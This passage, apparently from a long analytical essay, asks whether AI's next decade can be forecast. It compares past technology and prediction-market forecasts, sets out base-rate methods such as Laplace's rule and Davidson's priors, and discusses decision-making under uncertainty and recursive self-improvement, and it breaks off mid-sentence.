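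This is evidence against the premise that a new mechanism makes past cases a poor guide, but only for economic effects. It doesn't help predict what AI will be able to do in ten years, which is what the popular claim is about. Slow adoption can also be hard to predict. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, but when LEAP asked experts what share of ride-hailing trips robotaxis would provide in 2030, a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said 40% or more.

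Revenue growth suggests that adoption may not be so slow this time. You and Bye write that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. They suggest that coding agents, which became much more useful in late 2025, may explain the acceleration in 2026. Hospitals and courts may adopt AI more slowly than programmers, who already work on computers and can test the results quickly.

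Fast revenue growth does not yet contradict the economists either. The two companies' combined revenue is about a thousandth of the world economy. It rose by $75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, less than 0.1% of world output, so it could keep growing quickly for some time without showing up clearly in national statistics.

It can't do so for long, however. If revenue triples every year, it will grow a thousandfold in about 6.3 years and equal today's world economy. You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it puts a limit on how long both trends can last. By about 2032, either revenue growth will have slowed sharply or AI will have changed the economy far more than the economists expect. Which happens depends partly on where the growth comes from. If existing products are reaching more customers, growth will slow as fewer potential customers remain, but each better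 model could start a new wave of adoption.

Some effects don't need wide adoption. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without any customer having to change how it worked. A small group that used AI to attack a power grid could cause great damage even if most businesses had never bought an AI product. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey thought AI could add most to growth by speeding up scientific research, where a few laboratories can make a discovery that matters to everyone. A proof or a better algorithm would not need the years of trials that a new drug would.

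These possibilities support the popular claim because, in each, an unforeseen ability could quickly have an unforeseen effect. Accurate forecasts of growth and employment would not show that forecasters can predict such events. The delay between ability and effect could be shortest in AI research, where the companies that develop the models are also among their first users.

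## How well earlier technologies and world events were forecast

AI is unusually hard to forecast only if forecasts of earlier technologies were more accurate at the same lead times. Researchers have graded old lists of predictions, tested trend lines on decades of cost data, and scored more than a million forecasts from prediction sites. A fair comparison requires probabilities, stated about ten years ahead, for things no machine could do at the time, and almost none of this material includes them.

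### Old lists of predictions

The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which names 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published a review in which eight judges from a range of scientific fields graded each prediction on a five-point scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Okay" and "Not Yet" down to "What?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% met this standard. The judges gave their highest grades to predictions such as cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their lowest to predictions such as human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

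A hit rate of 45% over 33 years might be respectable for such bold predictions, but Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Because that statement is ambiguous, Muehlhauser also considered the book's list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept even odds, "give or take a factor of five". At most, that means odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have given the 100 main predictions a probability above 83%.

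Suppose the forecasters gave each prediction a 90% chance and 45% came true. Their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, while someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Much of this error was bias. Correcting it by saying 45% every time would still have given a score just under 0.25, because using the same probability for every prediction doesn't distinguish those that will come true from those that won't.

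Forecast accuracy differed a great deal between fields. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) rated about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication as correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. It suggests that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may have made computing easier to predict. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data. Of the nine attributes of past forecasts they tested, only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

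Computing was the one field where forecasters in the 1960s did well. This counts against the claim that AI is uniquely hard to foresee, since AI is a branch of computing. But progress in computing also sped up, as it has in AI. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change would have expected far more change than happened in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles, and less than happened in electronics.

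These hit rates are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. Lasers already existed in 1967, so a prediction that they would have "multiple applications" could hardly fail. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many predictions they accepted, and they agreed least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline for telling insight from safe guesses. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 review for the US Defense Department. The review warned against forecasts without dates, measures or testable events, and found that extending quantitative trends predicted timing better than expert opinion did.

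Older predictions did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists in a technology predicted it no better than other people did. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

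The forecast dates are the part of these records most relevant to AI. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict too late a date for an event as too early a one, so moving every forecast date earlier or later by the same amount would not have removed the errors.

### Trend lines for 53 technologies

Cost data can show how widely forecast errors scatter, which a hit rate can't. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They modeled each cost as a *random walk with drift*, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock whose effect is permanent.

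A forecaster who has m yearly changes on record takes their average as the drift and extends it t years ahead. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds a variance of K² a year, where K is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. Its variance is K²/m, and since the mistake repeats every year, it contributes t² times that amount. Together,

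error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

For a lead time of ten years this gives the following.

| Yearly changes on record (m) | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the misjudged drift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 K² | 16.7 K² | 5.2 K |
| 20 | 10 K² | 5 K² | 3.9 K |
| Unlimited | 10 K² | 0 | 3.2 K |

In practice the forecaster must estimate K from the same short record. This multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises the first two errors to 6.7 and 4.1 times the estimated noise.

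A short record therefore means a wider error range for forecasts of any young technology, even one that progresses steadily. METR's time-horizon data go back only to 2019, so AI is at the 6-year end of the table. With 20 years of data, forecasters could expect smaller errors in their ten-year forecasts, even if AI progress had become no steadier.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data by making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the preceding six years of costs. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. The forecasts showed no significant bias at lead times of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend.

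The 53 technologies are a favourable sample, because a forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would keep falling. The sample leaves out 13 technologies, including nuclear power. Nuclear costs in the United States rose, and for several decades experts forecast them too low by a factor of about three. This error was systematic, so a forecaster who noticed it could have corrected for it by tripling the estimates.

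Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across the sample, K is roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly drift. The next table applies the formula to forecasts ten years ahead for five of the technologies, assuming each has 20 yearly changes on record.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | K | Typical error in level | Typical error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | 8% | 0.05 | 1.2 times | 2.4 years |
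| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.8 times | 5.8 years |
| Computer memory | 36% | 0.38 | 4.4 times | 3.3 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.5 times | 1.9 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 25 times | 3.8 years |

The timing column divides the error by the drift to show how many years of normal progress the error represents. DNA sequencing looks far harder to forecast than solar panels when judged by the error in level, but it was easier when judged by the error in timing.

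### Political events and long lead times

World events have a much larger forecasting record, though mostly at short lead times. Philip Tetlock became interested in expert forecasts in the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). In his 20-year study, the average expert did only slightly better than guessing, and accuracy fell towards chance at about five years ahead. In the later study of slow-moving variables, experts looked 25 years ahead and still got a good Brier score of 0.07. This may mean only that these variables rarely change, because if the events in question happened 7.6% of the time, anyone who gave each of them a 7.6% chance would also have scored 0.07.

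The largest study so far appeared in PNAS in October 2026. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus on 12 subjects. Events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that this was true even a quarter of the way between a question's opening and its close. Accuracy improved later mainly because people became better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

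The study also found that forecasters consistently overestimated the probability of events in technology, international relations and military conflict, and underestimated the probability of events in elections. Forecasts of AI benchmark scores were biased in the opposite direction from the technology forecasts, so correcting them for the technology bias found on these sites would have made them less accurate.

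An early version of *The knowability of the future* suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, makes the weaker claim that the forecasts contain meaningful information. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) therefore compared prediction markets with other available forecasts and found that the markets consistently beat all of them except bookmakers' odds, so they carry information.

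The result is also weak evidence about forecasts made a decade ahead. A question can be a quarter of the way through its life a few days after it opens. The data cover only ten years, so hardly any questions can have had a lead time close to that.

Studies that sort forecasts by calendar time before the outcome find that calibration is worse for more distant events. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a 2013 study of 1,787 markets by Page and Clemen, who found that prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before settlement but significantly biased for events further off. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this effect using 292 million trades. On Kalshi, the calibration slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month before settlement. A slope of 1 means prices match how often events happen, and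 a higher slope means prices are too close to 50%. If the slope applies to the logarithm of the odds, as is usual, an event priced at 70 cents more than a month ahead had about a 75% chance of happening.

Some of this bias comes from the delay before a contract pays out. If a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in two years is worth only 91 cents today, so a reader who takes the price as a probability will think a certain event is only 91% likely. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) adjusted prices for the delay, which removed much of the distortion in contracts with more than 180 days to run. But the Brier scores improved only modestly, because they also reflect uncertainty about what will happen, which the adjustment doesn't reduce.

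### AI systems as forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions about events that had not happened yet, compared language models with people on 200 questions, and expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports this and adds that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Summer Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. Metaculus' own analysis of its spring tournament is titled *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026).

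It is less clear how much of this is independent judgement. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and some systems are given the market price before they answer. *The copier line* cites an earlier test in which one model's answers almost perfectly matched the prices it had been shown. In the paper's own analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only two did significantly better, whereas about 13 would have done so by luck if all 527 had been exactly as good as the market.

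The methods that improve AI forecasters also depend on fast feedback. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winners in one tournament combined several forecasts. Adjusting the bots' probabilities using earlier results improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This adjustment can remove bias because hundreds of short questions are settled within months. The first results for ten-year forecasts made today will arrive in 2036. Testing a model on questions from 2016 is not a good substitute, since its training data probably includes what happened.

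Short-range questions also test a different skill than long-range ones. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, when the growth rate is estimated from six yearly changes, error in that estimate accounts for 4% of the variance in forecast error three months ahead and 62% ten years ahead. A forecaster who is excellent at three months has shown that they can follow the news and judge how much can change in that time, but their score hardly depends on whether they know the growth rate or when it will change.

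### Whether AI's errors are outside the historical range

At lead times of one or two years, AI's errors look normal for something that improves so quickly. METR's long-run trend in the spring of 2025 implied a time horizon about a year and a half later that was too short by a factor of nearly four. The cost data give a rough idea of what to expect. A quantity that doubles every seven months has a yearly drift of 1.19 on the natural logarithmic scale, so the relationship between drift and noise puts K at about 0.92. With six years of data and a lead time of 1.5 years, the typical error is then

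0.92 × √(1.5 + 1.5²/6) ≈ 1.26

which is a factor of about 3.5. If squared errors are twice as large as the formula says, as they were for the 53 technologies, the factor is about 6. The actual miss was of ordinary size. This is one miss, however, and the time horizon is not a cost. It also grew faster than anything in the sample, so the calculation extends the relationship past the data behind it.

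Forecasters have made larger errors about other technologies over similar periods. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about two years ahead that overestimated the capacity of carbon-removal machines by a factor of 32 or more.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers allows a looser comparison over seven years. Their answers implied that AI would reach about 9 of 32 milestones by 2023, and by one count it reached 10. Kahn and Wiener apparently expected at least 83 of their 100 innovations to occur, and about 45 did. The AI researchers should have had an easier task because they were forecasting over a much shorter period, but their record doesn't suggest that AI was harder to forecast.

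Even the largest timing error about AI has a rough equivalent in earlier technology forecasts. Researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a median estimate of about 30 years for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and AI solved one 28 years earlier than that. Kahn and Wiener expected human hibernation lasting months or years to be possible within 33 years, and it is now at least 26 years late. I chose both cases because they are extreme, so they show only that errors of this size are not new. One event came early and the other is late, and an early arrival may be much worse for a planner.

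There is no fair comparison for ten-year forecasts of AI abilities. The cost data include thousands of long-range forecasts, but they only cover prices of products that already existed. The trend in transistor prices did not indicate that people would use transistors to build search engines. The old lists do cover new inventions, but they gave no clear probabilities, and judges decided afterwards what the wording meant. Few ten-year forecasts of AI have come due under rules that anyone could apply.

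The cost data can provide a provisional error estimate for the time-horizon trend itself. With seven years of data, the same calculation gives a typical ten-year error in the time horizon of a factor of about 90, or about 600 if squared errors are again twice as large. These errors are equivalent to being wrong about timing by roughly four years and five and a half years, respectively. The formula gives about six years for solar panels with 20 years of data, before any such doubling. On this evidence, forecasts of how capable AI will be in a given year could miss by more than those for any of the 53 technologies, but forecasts of when it will reach a given level would not necessarily do so.

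The evidence from short-range forecasts therefore doesn't support the premise that forecasters did better with earlier technologies, and the premise is untested for ten-year forecasts. It could still be true if AI's growth rate changes more often, or by more, than the growth rates in the sample did. The formula assumes a constant drift. The historical errors include some breaks in trend, but none of the technologies in the sample could research how to improve itself.

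## Choosing past cases to compare with AI, and what to do when none fits

Anyone who believes that AI is a new kind of technology can object to comparing it with solar panels and DNA sequencing. Forecasters hear "this time is different" about most new ventures. Their main way of judging that claim is to choose a *reference class* (a set of similar past cases), find the *base rate* (how often the outcome happened in that class), and then adjust for whatever is special about the new case.

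### The outside view

The method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in the 1970s that people predict badly because they think about the details of the case in front of them and ignore how similar cases turned out. They called reasoning from the details the *inside view* and reasoning from similar cases the *outside view*.

Kahneman's favourite example came from a team he led that was writing a school textbook. Its members guessed that they needed about two more years, but the book took eight. Moments after they guessed, Kahneman asked the team's expert on school curricula how similar teams had done. The expert, who had also guessed about two years, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

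The outside view worked there because many teams had written textbooks. There are no past AGIs, so a forecaster has to decide what AGI is similar to, and that decision can determine the forecast. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about the history of technology, and much less about the technology itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he holds that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole stays exponential. From the same history, a person who treats language models as a single technology will expect a plateau, while a person who treats them as the latest stage of computing will expect growth to continue.

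A badly chosen reference class can produce a very wrong forecast. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Laplace's rule

The simplest approach uses a single fact, which is that people have tried to build AGI for some number of years without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases, using the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance, p, of producing AGI, and that at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). After n failures, the chance of k more is therefore

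(n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)

AI became a research field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. Counting from then, the chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. But someone could fairly start counting in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest, because the hand-written rules of early AI are a poor guide to today's methods. After 14 years without AGI, the chance is 1 − 15/25, or 40%. Both figures assume that nobody has built AGI yet, which OpenAI's president disputes.

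### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, who later built the compute model that gave 2043 as its date for AGI, tried to make such choices less arbitrary in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021). He points out that Laplace's rule is absurdly optimistic at the start. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rising to 99% if each lasts a month. The unit hardly matters today, since counting in months from 1956 still gives about 12%, but the excessive optimism at the start still inflates the result.

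Davidson's version has four inputs: the chance of success on the first attempt, the date when the attempts began, the definition of an attempt, and a number that controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first attempt has a chance of 1/N, and the last input has the value he prefers, the chance of success within k more attempts is

1 − (N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The formula gives these results for the ten years from the end of 2026, with each year as one attempt.

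| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With Davidson's central choice of 1/300 for the first-year chance, the start date changes the answer by half a percentage point instead of 28. If people expected from the beginning that AGI would be hard, a few decades of failure should not change their minds much.

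The argument now moves to the first-year chance. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
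| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

None of these classes is very reliable. The first relies on 11 successful projects with a median duration of 75 years, and Davidson had to guess how much to correct for the failed projects missing from the list. The limit of 1/130 assumes that history contains two technologies with an impact comparable to AGI's. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. That base rate may also be out of date, because it describes how quickly people solved conjectures before AI produced the Navier–Stokes proof and helped with the Riemann hypothesis.

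The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. With the central first-year chance, Davidson's estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% if he counted calendar years, 8% if he counted the work of researchers and 15% if he counted growth in training compute. The last two are higher because both inputs were growing fast, so each coming year would contain more attempts. He gave the three versions equal weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

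His method therefore makes the judgments visible, and it rules out a few bad ones, but the forecaster still has to make them. It also deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be adjusted with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't. Suppose agents can do a week's work, and a forecaster thinks this evidence has a ratio of ten. A starting estimate of 1% then becomes 9%, one of 8% becomes 47%, and one of 18% becomes 69%. If the ratio is only two, 8% becomes 15%. The adjustment can matter more than the base rate, and forecasters have no reference class for deciding whether the ratio should be two or ten.

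### How often technologies jump

Base rates are more useful for a narrower question that matters to every trend line about AI, which is how often progress in a technology changes abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends. It measured each one in years of earlier progress:

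size of jump = progress since the last record ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record

If a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and is now 800, the technology has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

The team found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but many were in patchy data where it was hard to say what the old trend had been. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

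- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the telegraph cables laid across the Atlantic in 1858 and 1866 (two events)
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile
- the first nuclear weapons, about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT
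- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 degrees above absolute zero

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, or about 1% per decade. The team had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technologies in general is probably lower. But the jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the average trend. If AI makes as much progress in ten years as other technologies made in a century or two, 1% may be too low.

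The measure also makes it hard for a fast-moving technology to register a jump, so a technology can surprise people often without ever producing one. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would have to multiply it by 145,000 at once. The leap on the MATH benchmark in 2022 came only about three years before Hypermind's forecasters expected it. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more. Even AlexNet, which many people treat as the start of modern AI, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

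Some jumps needn't have surprised anyone. The first intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets had been gaining speed faster than planes, and an unpowered missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace notes that someone who followed both trends could have predicted the leap. The size of a jump also depends on which curve the forecaster fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. The second curve fitted the earlier ships better.

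The study's most useful finding for ten-year forecasts may be how often the rate of progress changed sharply, which Grace calls a quick observation. This happened at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, had been rising by 0.4 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. AI's speed-up in 2024 is therefore an ordinary kind of event. But the trends' histories ranged from a few years to several thousand, so the finding can't be converted into the chance of a sharp change per decade that a forecaster would need.

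The choice of class matters here too. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers whether AI will be more like big ships and buildings, which are mostly enlarged versions of existing things, or more like lasers and nuclear weapons. Large language models partly resemble both, since developers built them by enlarging earlier models and then found new abilities in them.

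### A scale of impact

Forecasters can also rank AI against past technologies. Nate Silver, a forecaster and writer, proposed a "Technological Richter Scale" in *On the Edge*, and thezvi quotes his definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. As with earthquakes, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below and about a tenth as common.

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
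| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, the printing press |
| 10 | Start of a new epoch | AI taking humanity's dominant place on Earth |

LEAP's panel has twice forecast where AI will stand in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in mid-2025 experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century (level 8 on the panel's scale) and a 32% chance that it would be at least a technology of the millennium (level 9). The public gave a 43% chance of at least level 8. In spring 2026, the institute reported that experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 70% to level 8 or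 above. Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

The evidence of unpredictability is how widely the answers spread, since a high rank only means a large impact, which need not be hard to foresee. In 2025 the experts gave a 15% chance that AI would rank no higher than the video recorder, but they also took level 10 seriously. That is a gap of four levels, or a factor of 10,000. thezvi would spread the answers differently, because he finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without soon reaching level 10. Nobody asked a panel the same question about the internet in 1990, so we can't tell whether this uncertainty is unusual.

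Impact does affect predictability indirectly, by limiting the past cases available for comparison. Silver says that about ten technologies at most belong at level 9, so anyone who ranks AI that high has very few to compare it with.

### Whether probabilities still apply

Some people conclude that when the reference class is this small, nobody should state a probability. The classic source for this view is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as a normal cost. Knight called this *risk*. He used *uncertainty* for situations so unusual that there is no group of similar cases to count, such as a decision to start a new kind of business. On this view, the gap between the 12% and the 40% from Laplace's rule shows that neither figure measures anything.

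Sarma and colleagues take a milder position in their review for RAND. They call AGI unprecedented and think historical analogies have limited value, but they accept that trends in compute and investment are informative. They advise using forecasts to build scenarios, as military planners do. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, would matter a great deal and would take a lot of preparation. The review says a good plan should be able to serve new goals, adapt to surprises and withstand shocks. It should also name in advance the events that would prompt planners to revise it, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help.

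They also object that an official can't learn from a bare probability, such as a 20% chance of some event, whether a particular policy would affect the event. They suggest asking for forecasts under different policies, which would mean producing more numbers.

The main reply to Knight is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that the bets people would accept reveal their beliefs. Suppose an official says the chance of a certain AI-assisted attack is unknowable, and turns down a $1 million precaution that would prevent $100 million of damage. Unless the official has some other reason, they are acting as if the chance were below 1%. Colleagues could challenge that number if the official wrote it down.

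Scenarios can hide beliefs in the same way. Sarma and colleagues say that another slump in AI research remains plausible, but they largely assume that current trends will continue and don't develop the slump in detail. Leaving a scenario undeveloped is a judgment about how much it matters, and probably about how likely it is. A scenario without a probability also can't be checked for accuracy with a Brier score. LEAP's organisers say they ask for detailed, verifiable forecasts partly to find out whose predictions were most accurate.

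In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed a weak point in Ramsey's argument. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability explains both choices, because red and black from the second urn would each need a chance below 50%. Theorists disagree about whether this preference is a mistake or sensible caution. A forecaster who finds it sensible can state a range, such as Davidson's 1% to 18%. A range still conveys what the forecaster believes, although a very wide one can hardly be wrong.

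### A decision that cannot wait

Google DeepMind had to make a decision of this kind about its safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which the company's researchers have to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the abilities that could cause them. Some approaches to safety might offer stronger guarantees but not be ready in time, while rougher ones are available sooner. The team found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, though it did not say how probable, and so it concentrated on methods that developers could quickly add to their existing training.

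A simplified version of the choice, with invented numbers, shows how a probability would help. Suppose a quick method would prevent 40% of the harm from powerful AI, no matter when the AI arrives. A thorough method would prevent 80%, but it can't be used until it has been developed for ten years. Let q be the chance that powerful AI arrives within those ten years.

| Plan | Harm prevented if AI arrives within ten years | If it arrives later | Average if q is 10% | Average if q is 60% |
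|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Thorough method | 0% | 80% | 72% | 32% |
| Half the money on each | 20% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| Thorough method, with a switch to the quick one after a timely warning | 40% | 80% | 76% | 56% |

If a planner can't switch methods, the thorough one is better on average when q is below 50%, and the quick one is better when q is above it. The planner therefore only needs to judge which side of 50% q is on, but forecasters disagree about that. Davidson's base rates and the median LEAP expert's forecast are well below 50% for the next ten years, while the forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland are above it. A planner who cares only about the worst case can ignore q and choose the quick method, but loses half the possible benefit if AI arrives late. Shah and colleagues' word "plausible" doesn't make clear whether they thought early arrival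 was likely or were guarding against the worst case.

Other decisions are easier. The $1 million precaution is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 1%, so an official who thinks the chance is somewhere between 2% and 40% can buy the precaution without narrowing that range.

The plan in the last row of the table is the kind Sarma and colleagues recommend, and it does at least as well as the others whether AI arrives early or late. But it works only if the warning comes early enough. If the quick method takes two years to put in place and q is 60%, the switching plan beats starting with the quick method only if the chance of two years' warning before an early arrival is more than one in three. The planner still relies on an uncertain probability, but now it is the chance of getting enough warning.

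RAND's example of a trigger may soon be met. METR's November figure was about one working week, at 50% success, and one more doubling would bring it to two weeks by the spring of 2027. Two years after that, at the same pace, models would be doing tasks that take a person more than two working years. Large jumps have been rare in the history of technology, which is a reason to expect some warning. Shah and colleagues also assume that AI's general abilities will not leap far ahead of the compute and research effort that go into them, but they set no limit on how fast those inputs could grow. If AI systems take over the research, progress could be smooth and still leave less than two years to react.

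## Whether AI that does AI research makes the past a poor guide

The strongest reason to think that the next decade will differ in kind from earlier ones is that AI systems may take over AI research. Unlike a solar panel, a model that can do research could help design its successor, which could then do the research faster.

### Good and Vinge

The British statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he thought it more probable than not that people would build the first one in the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable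 way". The century ended without one, so his forecast of more than 50% gets a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared the creation of superhuman intelligence to the rise of human beings. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Even faster minds, he argued, would bring a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he still predicted when superhuman intelligence would arrive, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

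Vinge's essay combines a claim about speed with a claim that people can't foresee what a greater intelligence will do. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. Forecasters could likewise know something about the outcome without knowing the details, though the details are often what people want to know. The claim about speed matters sooner, because research could accelerate well before AI surpasses people at everything.

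### A model with one unknown number

Suppose that some measure of AI capability takes 12 months to double, and that each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is not 1, then

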